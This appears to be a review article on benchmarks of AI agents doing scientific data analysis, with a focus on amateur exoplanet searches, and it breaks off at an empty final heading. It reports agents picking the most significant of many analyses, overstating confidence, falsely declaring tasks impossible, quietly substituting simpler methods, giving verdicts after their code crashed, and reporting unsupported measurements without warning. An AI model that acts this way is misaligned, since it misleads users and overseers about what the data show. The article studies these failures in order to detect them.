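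Liu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to efficiency, since runs that would have hit a limit now finished. But efficiency can't explain all of it. Working faster doesn't by itself make an answer right, and the share of Gemini's Medium submissions with the right orbits rose from 39 to 82 percent.

The guides also tell the agent to reject any period longer than the time span of the observations. This is sensible for most data, but an agent that applied the rule strictly to the star with 107 days of measurements would have rejected the outer planet.

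### No passes on 20 real stars

In the test's worst result, eight models each tried three times to recover the planets around 20 real stars, and none of the 480 attempts passed. Professional astronomers had already found all of these planets, and Liu and colleagues got the published values when they refitted each system with a standard program.

The zeros don't mean that the agents found no planets. To score an orbit, the test first computes a distance d from the true one:

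d = 4 × (typical difference between the velocity curves / K) + |ln(P′/P)| + ½ |ln(K′/K)| + ½ |e′ − e|

K is the size of the wobble, P is the period, and e is the eccentricity, or how stretched the orbit is. A prime marks the agent's value. The match score is e⁻ᵈ (here e is the number 2.718), averaged over the planets, and it must reach 0.8 to pass. For a circular orbit, an error of about 7 percent in K is enough to fail, even if the agent gets everything else right. Astronomers would want that precision in a discovery paper, but it is a demanding standard for a search that only needs to flag a star for further study.

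Strictness doesn't explain why the best attempts failed, because their errors were far larger than 7 percent. For HD 88133, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right period of 3.4 days but a wobble of 77.6 metres per second, compared with the published 36.1. The planet's estimated mass would be too high by the same factor. For HD 69830, several models found the correct periods of all three planets but overestimated the wobbles. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from three different companies, got nearly the same wrong sizes. Errors this similar probably have a common cause, perhaps a fitting routine that all three used or something in how the task presents the data.

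The zeros are also hard to interpret because the conventional programs' scores on the real stars are missing. Those programs might have solved several of these tasks or none, so it's hard to tell how much of the failure is due to the agents and how much to the test. Some of the tasks look easy. HD 189733, for example, has one known planet and a wobble of 205 metres per second, which is very large for this field, although the star is active and there are only 33 measurements.

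### Faults that leave only indirect traces

Stargazer's agents know that they are looking for planets, and every data set has at least one. An amateur's request is often vaguer. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to the amateur's, using simulated business records.

In their simulation, goods pass from producers through a wholesaler to shops and customers. Some producers deliver bad batches of certain products. The records contain no information on quality, but customers buy less of a bad product, shops order less of it and the wholesaler changes its deliveries. From these effects, the agent has to work out which producers delivered bad batches of which products. It must decide for itself what a fault would look like in the records, much as an agent searching light curves for "anything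 unusual" would. But it knows that there is a fault to find, so the test is easier than a fully open search.

The score is the Jaccard index, the number of correct items on the agent's list divided by the number of items that are on the list, in the true answer or in both. If ten combinations are faulty and the agent names ten, of which eight are right, it scores 8/12, or 0.67. The index combines recovery rate and purity:

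1/J = 1/recovery + 1/purity − 1

Across 15 model configurations and 300 runs, the mean score was 0.36. A run with that score might have found about half the faults, with about half of its reported faults wrong, or all of them, with 64 percent of its reported faults wrong. The published averages don't distinguish the two cases.

GPT-5.4 had the highest mean score, 0.87, when set to its highest reasoning effort. The next best configuration scored 0.65. At low effort, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, did worse at high effort, scoring 0.34 compared with 0.46 at low effort.

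Repeated runs of most configurations also varied widely. GPT-5.4 mini at its highest effort averaged 0.43, with a typical spread between identical runs of about 80 percent of that mean, so a single run might give an excellent answer or a nearly worthless one. These spreads are rough estimates because each condition had only five runs.

A clearer prompt and extra summary tables barely changed the overall mean. Weakening the signal cut the mean from 0.41 to 0.23. This drop is a problem for amateurs, because the planets still undiscovered in a well-searched archive mostly have weak signals.

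### Single steps succeed and full runs fail

A search also has several steps, and a good score on each one doesn't guarantee a good final result. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how step scores differed from final results in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*. They used data from experiments in which scientists switch on chosen neurons in fruit flies with light and film how the flies walk. Getting from the films to a result takes seven steps, including tracking each fly, locating its legs, classifying its behaviour and testing for differences between groups.

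The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in several agent programs. Agents given a single step and correct inputs nearly always succeeded at computing movement features and classifying walking. Agents using Opus also solved the final statistical step. No agent tracked the flies' bodies well enough in any of the 12 attempts.

When the agents had to do the whole job, they found 1 of the 48 real effects in 12 runs, a recovery rate of about 2 percent. Bad tracking was not the only cause, because the last step still failed in every run after the researchers replaced the agents' tracking with correct tracking. The last step passed in three of six runs when the researchers supplied correct results for all the earlier steps.

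If seven independent steps each worked 90 percent of the time, the whole chain would work 48 percent of the time. Agents in the fly study did worse than this arithmetic predicts, because steps they could do in isolation went wrong more often inside a long run. They trained simpler models, left out refinements they had used before and saved files in the wrong format. This suggests giving an agent one stage of a planet search at a time and checking each output before the next stage, although nobody has tested that advice on light curves.

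The agents improved their work steadily when they had a score to aim for. In leg tracking, labelled examples provided a score, and every run with more than one version ended better than it began. In body tracking, the agents had to judge quality themselves, and four of eight such runs submitted something worse than their first attempt. They looked at images of their results but often missed obvious faults or explained them away. A planet search has some steps with a score and some without. An agent can measure how much scatter a filter removes, but it can't tell from any number in the data whether the filter has also removed a planet's signal.

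Agents tend to do better when the data are already in a clean table. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analyses of 48 social science papers. The three best agents matched the direction of the original effect more than 85 percent of the time, and their estimates of its size fell within the original's 95 percent confidence interval more than 70 percent of the time.

Even there, small choices in the code can change the answer. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) reports 27 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on records of 7,802 eyes treated for a common cause of sight loss. The researchers used three versions, Chat, Code and Cowork, which differ in how much the agent may do on its own. They gave the agent either only the data and a request for research questions, an aim for which it had to plan the analysis, or a complete plan.

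The agent named suitable methods in all nine runs when given only an aim. But seven of those runs analysed 5,794 eyes instead of the published study's 5,978. The code in all six Chat and Code runs used "greater than" where it should have used "greater than or equal to", so repeating the analysis would have given the same wrong number.

With a complete plan, one run failed outright and seven of the other eight selected the right eyes. But the agent often made a new error by including the number of injections in a formula, despite an instruction in the plan to leave it out and an explanation of why. The main result, which describes how starting vision affects the chance of reaching good vision, was 12 to 15 percent too low in four of the eight runs. With the vaguer instructions, it was about right in seven of nine runs, after conversion to the same units. The low results were easy to miss because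 the code ran and the numbers looked reasonable.

The published analysis was also imperfect, since several variables violated one of its statistical model's assumptions when the researchers tested it. Tests like this one measure agreement with experts, which is usually close to correctness but not the same thing.

### Whole astronomy papers

Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ReplicationBench*, asked agents to reproduce the main results of 19 astrophysics papers, split into 107 tasks. The agents had the data and the text, with the answers removed, and up to six hours. (One of the authors was Nolan Koblischke, who a year later used Claude to find a dwarf planet candidate.)

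The best model in the October 2025 version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 19.3 percent. A later version added Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 22 percent, and GPT-5, which scored 18 percent. When the models had to guess without running code, Sonnet 4.5 still scored about 5 percent, so a little of its success may have come from memory. Sonnet 4.5 reached 39 percent if only the best of its attempts counted, but picking the best attempt requires knowing the answer.

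Agents failed partly because they stopped too early. GPT-5 typically ran for 18 minutes and o3 for 5. Some agents wrongly reported that a task was impossible, and others replaced the paper's method with a simpler one. Ye and colleagues warn that a non-expert might not notice such substitutions.

These scores are out of date, and there appear to be none for the models of 2026. Later tests in other fields still show a gap between partial and complete success. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which covers several sciences, GPT-6 Astra earned 59 percent of the available credit but fully reproduced only 13 of 93 tasks. The research institute Ai2 (2026) found that GPT-5.5 had raised scores on coding and data analysis, but that complete research workflows remained much harder than their parts.

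### Newer models and the missing light curves

All the models in Stargazer, the fly study and the medical study are older than those used in the autumn's amateur searches. The newest model in the business test is GPT-5.4. The Stargazer web page lists only the original eight models.

Newer models could score much higher, but how much higher is uncertain. On the 85 engineering tasks of *PLE* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 14 percent and its successor, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 43 percent in the same agent program. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 50 percent. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning, GPT-5.4 solved 0.9 percent of the problems on a first attempt and GPT-5.5 solved 21.7 percent. The 5 percent score on Stargazer's Hard tasks is therefore a poor guide to what a model from November 2026 would score. We can't estimate that score from these gains, because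 a model can improve a lot at engineering without getting better at judging weak signals in noisy data.

No published test seems to measure how many known planets an agent recovers from light curves without being told where they are, which is what an amateur most needs to know. In tests where a model classifies images of changes in the sky, another program has already found the change, so the model doesn't have to search for it.

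Santhanalakshmi Ganesan comes closest to measuring this recovery rate, with figures for the program that checked the agents' claims about TESS data. The program's final version accepted 47 of 60 candidates from TESS's official list (78 percent) and 30 of 49 known planets around stars that TESS had observed only in its full-frame images (61 percent). These rates cover only the checking step, after a claim has been made. If the agents had proposed 80 percent of the planets in the second group, a hypothetical and generous figure, the whole search would have recovered about 49 percent of them.

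The program also rejected all 80 random fake claims, but this result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3.7 percent. At that rate, one false claim for each of the roughly 17,000 stars in the search would have produced more than 600 false planets.

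## How often do agents report an effect in data that contain none?

Researchers measure false findings by giving agents null data, which contain no real signal, and counting how often the agents report one anyway. The best measurements come from tables of business, medical and social records and from simulated experiments. There seem to be no such measurements for agents searching telescope data.

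Most of these tests use a p-value, the probability that chance alone would give a result at least as strong as the one observed. Many fields call a result significant when p is 0.05 or less, so a sound analysis of data that contain no effect should still give a significant result about 5 percent of the time. In astronomers' units, 0.05 is about 2 sigma, far looser than the 7.1 sigma that Kepler's pipeline required.

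### Yes-or-no questions about shuffled tables

A simple way to make null data is to shuffle a real table. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) uses 11 tables from published research, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The researchers shuffled each column separately, so every column kept its values but a player's skin tone no longer had anything to do with that player's red cards.

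GPT-5.2-Codex analysed each real table and each shuffled table 100 times, answering each time with a number from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The researchers also varied the task in ways that shouldn't affect a good analyst. In some runs they added irrelevant columns or scrambled the column names, and in others they began the question by stating a firm belief that the answer was yes or no.

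They then applied two checks. The first, the Yes check, tests whether the average score on the real table is above 50 by more than chance variation between runs would explain. A program resamples the 100 scores 10,000 times, and the table passes if fewer than 5 percent of the resampled averages are 50 or below.

The Overlap check compares the scores on the real table with those on the shuffled one:

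overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

Here f_real and f_shuffled are smoothed histograms of the scores, each with a total area of 1. The formula calculates the area under whichever curve is lower at each score x. An overlap of 0 means the agent never gives the same score to real and shuffled data, and an overlap of 1 means it can't tell them apart. The researchers set the pass mark at 0.2.

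An agent that says yes to everything would pass the Yes check but fail the Overlap check. An agent that averages 40 on the real table and 10 on the shuffled one has noticed something in the data, but 40 is too low to count as a yes, so it would pass the Overlap check and fail the Yes check.

| Question | Average score, shuffled | Average score, real | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
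| Do better-looking teachers get better ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.07 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.10 | Both |
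| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location decide fights between monkey groups? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people take fewer precautions for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simpler page layout speed up dyslexic readers? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.68 | Neither |
| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.75 | Neither |
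| Does children's copying of others vary with culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.84 | Neither |

The agent leaned towards yes on the schools table, but its scores varied so much that they overlapped with its scores on noise. The mortgage table had a slightly lower average score but still passed both checks. A single run on either table could easily have come out as yes or no, and classifying them took 50 to 100 runs. For eight of the other tables, 5 to 10 runs were usually enough.

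Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a yes is poorly supported for 6 of the 11 tables. In five of those six cases the agent mostly answered no on the real table, and nobody knows the true answers, so 6 of 11 (55 percent) is not a false-positive rate.

The shuffled runs are a better guide to false findings, and the agent usually answered no in those too. If the scores followed a bell curve, the published averages and spreads would imply that about 4 percent of all shuffled runs scored above 50. The share would be close to zero for most tables and about 18 percent for the table on children's copying. This estimate is crude because agents' scores tend to clump, but it suggests that asking a fairly plain question and telling the agent to respect statistical significance keeps false findings rare.

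### How noise got a confident yes

When the agent reported an effect in a shuffled table, the researchers nearly always found one of two reasons. One was that the agent misread the statistics. In one run on the shuffled affairs table, 25.7 percent of people without children had had an affair, compared with 24.7 percent of people with children. The two tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large most of the time. The agent still wrote that the data gave evidence for an effect and scored its answer 80.

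In other runs the agent tried several analyses and based its answer on the most significant one. With the shuffled table on children's copying, it found no effect of age or culture on whether children copied others at all. It then tested whether they copied the majority and found a few differences between the eight places studied. The strongest had a p-value of about 0.006, and the agent scored its answer 70. Comparing seven places with an eighth on two outcomes takes 14 tests. If the tests were independent, at least one would give a p-value that small about 8 percent of the time, so the researchers should expect several such results in 100 runs on shuffled data.

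The agent's estimates of its own reliability were of little use as a warning. A second copy of GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed each analysis and estimated how many of 100 slightly different re-analyses would give a more positive answer. The correlation between these estimates and the actual results was 0.34 on real tables and only 0.18 on shuffled ones (1 would mean the rankings matched perfectly). Most of the estimates fell between 30 and 70, regardless of the analysis.

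Human analysts also disagree about such tables. Human research teams answered yes to the red-card question in 76 percent of their 29 reports, and the agent answered yes in 86 percent of its runs.

### Picking the best of ten analyses

Human researchers have long anchored on the most significant result. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this inflates false findings when an agent does it. They took real records of racing drivers, classified advertisements, Amazon products and beer reviewers, and used a virtual coin flip to assign each driver, advertisement, product or reviewer to a treatment group or a control group. The treatment was imaginary, so any difference between the groups came from luck.

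Eleven language models each analysed 240 such experiments. They were told that a product team believed in the treatment and wanted to know whether its effect was significant. Each agent had ten rounds, and in each round it could adjust for different facts, such as a customer's number of orders in the past 90 days. Such adjustment is good practice because it removes differences unrelated to the treatment. But the agent saw the estimated effect and p-value after every round, and at the end it chose which analysis to report.

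When the models could change their analysis after seeing the data, they reported a significant effect in 9.6 to 12.5 percent of experiments (11.1 percent overall), instead of the expected 5 percent. When they had to choose each analysis before seeing the data it applied to, the range fell to 5.4 to 7.9 percent (6.8 percent overall).

The models' first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results, were significant in 7.5 percent of experiments. Because this rate was already above 5 percent, the search itself raised the rate by about half rather than doubling it. The excess in the first analyses could be mostly luck if all eleven models analysed the same 240 sets of coin flips, as seems likely. A true rate of 5 percent would give an average of 12 false findings in 240 experiments, and 18 (7.5 percent) would not be very surprising.

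Ten independent tests would produce at least one false finding 40 percent of the time. The rate here was much lower because the ten analyses used the same people or products and the same coin flips, so their results mostly agreed.

### Why the order matters

When there is no real effect, each person or product contributes an error to the estimate:

error = (A − ½) × w

A is 1 if the coin flip chose the treatment group and 0 if it chose the control group. The weight w depends on the outcome and on the adjustment the agent chose. If the agent fixes w before the flip, the error is equally likely to be +w/2 or −w/2, so it averages to zero.

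If the agent already has the complete data, the flips have happened, and by luck the estimate is a little above or below zero. Each new adjustment changes the weights, so some adjustments push the estimate further from zero and others pull it back. The agent sees the effect of each and keeps the one that looks best. The weights now depend on the flips, so the errors no longer cancel on average. The p-value formula still assumes a single analysis chosen in advance, so the p-value makes the result look stronger than it is.

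The remedy by He and colleagues, which they call Lock Before Reveal, splits the experiment into ten batches:

1. The agent commits to an analysis for the first batch without seeing that batch's groups or outcomes.
2. The system reveals the batch, applies the analysis and records the result permanently.
3. The agent studies the revealed batch as much as it likes and chooses an analysis for the next one.
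4. After the last batch, the system combines all ten recorded results.

The agent may still choose an adjustment for the second batch because it happened to exaggerate the effect in the first. But the second batch's coin flips are independent of the first's, so the adjustment is as likely to shrink the estimate as to inflate it. The final estimate uses every batch and is right on average however the agent searches.

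The protection comes entirely from the timing. When the researchers took the analyses proposed under this rule, reran them on the complete data and kept the most significant, the false-positive rate rose back to between 8.8 and 12.1 percent. The number of batches also has to be fixed in advance, because an agent that stops as soon as the running total looks significant is again choosing based on the results.

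Predictions of future transits work the same way. Rabtsevich published his predicted times before TESS observed the star again, so his search could not have fit chance patterns in the new observations.

### "One compelling finding"

The agents in that experiment could choose how to adjust, but all answered the same question. False findings become far more common when the agent also chooses the question. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54 and 98 percent of the time, including 54 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 88 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol.

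For comparison, someone who runs 15 independent tests on data with no effect and reports the best one will have a significant result 54 percent of the time. With 41 tests, this rises to 88 percent. A table with a few outcomes and a few subgroups easily allows that many tests.

An agent can report a false effect without cheating. Even if it chooses a sensible method, runs it correctly and describes it accurately, the p-value will still be wrong if the agent chose that analysis after seeing the data. Some of the agents tried to correct for the number of tests, but this didn't fix the problem because they had also used the data to decide which tests to count.

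Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that takes advantage of the fact that an agent, unlike a human researcher, can start again with no memory of its first attempt. They rerun it on many random subsamples of the data and record how often it picks the same analysis. Let a be that share among subsamples where the analysis gives a p-value at least as small as the original p, and b the share among the others. Then

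corrected p = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

If the agent picks the analysis as often in the favourable subsamples as in the others, the p-value doesn't change. But if p is 0.03 and the agent picks the analysis in 60 percent of the favourable subsamples and 30 percent of the others, the corrected p-value is about 0.058, which is no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings back to nearly 5 percent. On real data, the agents varied a lot. In data from a minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to choose its analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. In another data set, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but still favoured its analysis by a factor of 2.4 when the result was significant.

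The method works only if the agent returns to the same analysis fairly often. It is probably poorly suited to an open-ended planet search, where the agent could choose a different star on each rerun.

### When the agent decides how much evidence is enough

An agent can also report too many false findings because its standard of evidence is low. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave agents data sets containing 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight other series that might predict them. The agents had to build a forecast that beat the historical average, but could conclude that none would. In 110 of the data sets, nothing predicted the returns.

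Four agents reported an effect in 16 to 44 percent of the data sets that contained none. A conventional test that corrects for the number of predictors gave a false positive in 8 percent.

In a second experiment, Liu added one sentence to the instructions for three of the agents, telling them to claim success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5 percent level after accounting for everything they had tried. The table gives the percentage of data sets in which each agent claimed success. The real signals were weak, explaining 1 percent of the variation in returns.

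| Agent or test | No signal, no rule | Real signal, no rule | No signal, with rule | Real signal, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34 | 74 | 3 | 45 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 59 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41 | 71 | 1 | 15 |
| Conventional test | 8 | 56 | not applicable | not applicable |

Without the rule, Opus and the two GPT models found more of the real signals than the conventional test, but only because they reported a signal more often. When Liu loosened the conventional test until it made as many false claims as each agent, none of the three clearly outperformed it. A fourth agent, the much weaker Qwen3-32B, did clearly worse than the test.

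The agents' stated probabilities help explain the high rates. Without the rule, the three stronger agents claimed success exactly when they put the chance of beating the average at 50 percent or more. That is a natural way to answer the question, but much laxer than the standard for a scientific finding. The probabilities were also too high. When the agents claimed success, they put the chance at 59 to 69 percent on average, but their forecasts beat the average in only 35 to 48 percent of cases.

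The one-sentence rule makes a reported signal much more likely to be real. If 1 data set in 10 contained a signal like the ones in the table, about 20 percent of Opus's claims would be true without the rule and about 65 percent with it. The 65 percent figure is uncertain because it depends on only three false claims in 110 data sets.

But the rule also made the agents miss far more real signals. The share that GPT-6.1 Sol found fell from 59 percent to 6 percent. A user who adds a similar sentence to the instructions for a planet search might get a report free of false detections mainly because the agent has stopped reporting weak signals.

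Agents claim to find signals more often when they are told to expect one. In a separate set of simulations, some with real signals and some without, Liu told the agents either that earlier research pointed to a real signal or that success was very unlikely. Opus claimed success in 61 percent of cases after the optimistic sentence and 32 percent after the sceptical one, and Terra did so in 87 and 34 percent. The optimistic sentence also increased the number of claims in data with no signal, so it did more than help the agents notice real signals.

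Running an agent again on the same data is a weak defence against false positives. Liu ran each agent three times on 20 data sets that contained no effect, and the three stronger agents gave the same verdict all three times in 70 to 85 percent of cases. A chance pattern in the data is still there on the second run, so the agent may well report it as an effect again.

### The wrong test for the data

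Agents can make some errors even when they don't search the data for effects. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) built P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks that each involve a single hypothesis. In one task, the question is whether telephone therapy reduces depression in older people who live alone. The agent gets the question and the data, chooses a statistical test, runs it and decides whether there is a significant effect. The right answers come from published analyses that the researchers reran and experts checked.

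GPT-5.4 reached the right decision in 92.9 percent of the 203 easy tasks and 58.3 percent of the 222 hard ones. The hard tasks either require a method whose assumptions the agent must check or contain deliberate flaws, such as extreme values. The errors include missed effects as well as false ones, so these figures don't give a false-positive rate.

A stricter score also requires roughly the right p-value. It converts the agent's p-value and the correct one to z-scores, the equivalent number of sigmas, which must differ by less than 0.5. If the correct p-value is 0.04, for example, anything from about 0.011 to 0.05 passes. By this standard GPT-5.4 solved 64.7 percent of the easy tasks and 30.5 percent of the hard ones. In many of its correct decisions, it therefore misjudged the strength of the evidence by at least 0.5 sigma.

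One of GPT-5.4's false findings was a link between the number of mutations in a tumour and the purity of the sample. A few extreme points made a straight-line fit highly significant, and GPT-5.4 used that fit even though it had noticed them. A test based on ranks, which limits the influence of any single point, showed no significant relationship. Light curves have the same problem when one large glitch and three small ripples add up to a 10-sigma score.

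Miao and colleagues also trained a small model, Fisher-R1, on simulated statistics problems. The larger version made the correct decision on 65.8 percent of the hard tasks, beating GPT-5.4. Most of the 213 failures they reviewed from the smaller version came from a poor choice of statistical model, mishandled flaws in the data, or code that didn't produce a usable answer. They found no case where the agent set up the right analysis but miscalculated the p-value, so rechecking the arithmetic would miss most of these errors.

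### Questions that the data can't answer

Sometimes the data can't settle a question. In a planet search, they may show a convincing dip but not which of two neighbouring stars it belongs to, as with Tripp's candidate. Wang, Danek and Sun (2025), in *BIODSA-1K*, tested whether agents admit this when it happens. They paired 100 claims from cancer research with data sets from unrelated studies that lacked the information needed to test them.

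Agents that wrote their code in a single attempt recognised the problem in only 57 percent of cases with o3-mini and 63 percent with GPT-4o. In the rest, they declared the claim true or false. An agent that planned its analysis and revised the plan as results came in recognised it in 92 percent. On the main set of claims, the single-attempt agents gave a verdict in about 13 percent of the cases where their code had crashed, so those verdicts can't have come from the data.

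When the data could settle a claim, the agents judged false claims true in about 5 to 16 percent of cases and true claims false in about 9 to 19 percent, depending on the agent and the type of study. The false claims were mostly published findings with the direction reversed, so the data usually contained a real effect in the other direction, and rejecting such a claim is a different task from recognising noise.

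These models are now very old, and newer agents are better at this when the request is neutral. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) included tasks where the correct response was to say that the data or code was missing. Claude Code did so every time and Codex 90 percent of the time. When the researchers reworded the request to push for a particular result, the rates fell to 70 and 60 percent. The new wording didn't lower the agents' overall accuracy, so the pressure seems to have caused errors mainly where no honest result was available.

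### From 110 data sets to 100,000 stars

Real planet searches apply one program to all the stars, with a threshold much higher than 2 sigma, so the number of false alarms in the first list of candidates depends mainly on the threshold and the noise. The 11 percent from He and colleagues therefore can't be multiplied by 100,000 stars to predict 11,000 false planets. That calculation would apply only if an agent analysed every star separately and reported anything above 2 sigma, a threshold at which even a perfect analysis would report about 5,000 false signals.

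Choosing among analyses increases the false-alarm rate by a larger proportion when the threshold is higher. Suppose an agent runs two analyses whose scores have a correlation of 0.9 and reports the higher score. If the noise is Gaussian, this raises the false-alarm rate by a bit more than a third at a 5 percent threshold and by about three quarters at 5 sigma, because an extreme fluke in one analysis is less likely than a mild one to show up in the other. The increase hardly matters at 7 sigma, where the rate is already very low, but it can matter for a candidate near 5 sigma.

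The low rates in these tests don't transfer to other data any better than the high ones do. GPT-6.1 Sol made no false claims in 110 null data sets under the strict rule, but an agent with a true rate of 1 percent would get that result about a third of the time, and at that rate it would make about 1,000 false claims in 100,000 stars with no signal. Showing that an agent raises fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 stars would require testing it on about 300,000 null light curves and finding no false alarms. The largest experiment described here had 2,640 data sets in each setting.

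When an amateur asks an agent to find a planet, the request is much like the one for a compelling finding. The 54 to 98 percent in that test is a rate per request, and an archive of 100,000 stars contains many more flukes than a small table. An agent that has to name its best candidate will always name one, so getting a candidate is hardly evidence of a planet.

The rates are probably most useful for the last stage of a search, when the agent judges a shortlist. Suppose a program has narrowed the archive to 50 signals, all of them noise. If the agent accepted 16 to 44 percent of them, as the agents without a rule did in the simulated returns, it would report 8 to 22 false planets. The actual rate could be higher, because a shortlist contains the noise that looks most like a planet. It could also be lower, because an agent judging a light curve can check other sectors and neighbouring stars,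 while the agents in the simulation had nothing comparable to check.

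## How do wrong results come to look right?

An agent can reach a convincing false result by choosing the most significant of several analyses, but also by miscalculating, making up data it couldn't get, or continuing after one of its own checks has contradicted its conclusion. If the analysis still runs without an error message and gives a plausible answer, it is a silent failure. This is worse than a crash for someone without training in astronomy, who would notice a crash but may not recognize a wrong answer.

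### Code that runs and gives the wrong number

In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) looked for silent failures in CMBAgent, an open-source research system made up of several language-model agents. On long tasks, one agent proposes a plan, another reviews it, and others carry it out, including an "engineer" that writes code and a "researcher" that interprets results (*Open Source Planning & Control System with Language Agents for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, 2025).

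Fourteen of the 18 tasks used CAMB, a standard program that predicts the pattern of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The agent had to write a script that gave CAMB the right settings, ran it and saved a curve. Rawat and Flek already had the correct curves, so a program could score each run:

score = settings accuracy × curve accuracy

A run that produces no usable file scores 0. Settings accuracy is 1 minus the weighted average relative error in the settings, and a missing setting counts as a 100 percent error. Curve accuracy combines three measures, and half the weight is on a concordance coefficient, which falls when the scale is wrong. A curve with the right shape that is ten times too tall has a perfect ordinary correlation with the true curve, but its concordance is at most 0.2.

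Each run then falls into one of four classes. The last column of the table is an inference about what a non-expert would notice.

| Class | Definition | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Code failure | No usable file | An error or a missing result |
| Wrong parameters | Settings accuracy below 0.5 | A plausible curve |
| Wrong computation | Settings accuracy at least 0.5, curve accuracy below 0.5 | A plausible curve |
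| Correct | Both at least 0.5 | A plausible curve |

The system scored 0.85 on average with CAMB's documentation and 0.15 without it, and that difference is the effect of the documentation alone. The paper's abstract instead compares 0.85 with "about 0", the score of a single call to GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. That call had neither the documentation nor the agent system, so the comparison combines the effects of both.

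It is unclear which models ran the agent. According to the methods section, CMBAgent used its default configuration, but according to the conclusion, all three set-ups ran on GPT-4o-mini. Either way, the scores are a poor guide to how well the models of late 2026 perform, though the kinds of mistake are still worth knowing.

The single call mostly failed visibly, with code failures in about 91 percent of runs. The agent without documentation had up to 50 rounds to get its code working, and 62 percent of its runs produced a usable file. But about 47 percent of all its runs, or roughly three quarters of those that produced a file, were wrong computations. Repairing crashes helps an agent finish more runs, but it doesn't make the answers right.

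When agents had documentation, nearly all the lost points came from two tasks, and the other 12 had an average score of about 0.98. In one of the two, most runs left out one option, which made the curve wrong by a factor of about 100,000. Errors of scale are easy to miss in a plot because plotting software fits the axes to the data.

Similar mistakes can happen in planet searches. Kepler's files give times in days from one starting date, and TESS's from another 2,167 days later. A program that confuses the two dates can find the right period for a planet in each data set and still predict its transits at the wrong times.

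### A measurement that the data can't make

The other four tasks were research problems. In one, the system received a table of distances and redshifts for Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars that all have nearly the same true brightness. It had to estimate the Hubble constant H₀, which is the present expansion rate of the universe, and Ω_Λ, which is dark energy's share of the universe's contents. Supernova data alone can determine Ω_Λ but not H₀.

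To see why, start with how bright a supernova looks. Astronomers measure this in magnitudes, m, with larger numbers for fainter objects:

m = M + 5 log₁₀(d / 10 parsecs)

M describes the true brightness and d is the distance. In an expanding universe, d equals (c / H₀) × g, where c is the speed of light and g depends only on the redshift z and on Ω_Λ. Substituting this gives

m = (M − 5 log₁₀ H₀) + 5 log₁₀ g(z, Ω_Λ) + a constant

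M and H₀ appear only together, in the first bracket. If H₀ rises by 10 percent, from 70 to 77 kilometres per second per megaparsec, every distance shrinks by about 9 percent. If the supernovae also give off 17 percent less light, they look as bright as before. Observing more supernovae doesn't help, because the two changes cancel for every one of them. Ω_Λ changes how brightness falls with redshift, so astronomers can measure it from the same data. To measure H₀, they also need to know the supernovae's true brightness, which they usually get from supernovae in nearby galaxies whose distances they know by other means.

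A careful analyst would therefore report Ω_Λ and say that these data can't determine H₀. In the four runs that finished, the system found an average Ω_Λ of 0.722, close to the published 0.720. It also reported H₀ as a measurement, with no warning in any of the four runs. It still scored 0.97 out of 1 on this task because the scoring covered only Ω_Λ.

Rawat and Flek call the addition of H₀ "unauthorised", but in their prompt they asked for a fit with both numbers. The system did as asked and failed to point out that the request was faulty. An amateur would probably make the same kind of request and miss the problem in the answer.

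They also say that the reported H₀ merely reflected the range of values that the analysis allowed, 50 to 90. The distances in the table could also lead to a false measurement, because someone must have calculated them by assuming a true brightness. A program that takes these distances at face value could return an impressively narrow range for H₀ that only reflects that assumption.

Repeating the run would have made the result look stronger, because the runs agreed with one another. In another task, which asked for the mass of the dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198, repetition would have helped a user spot the error. The five answers differed by a factor of up to about 800, and none was close to the published value. Again the system did not warn that its estimates were physically unreasonable, so a user with only one run would have had little reason to doubt the answer.

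### Data that never existed

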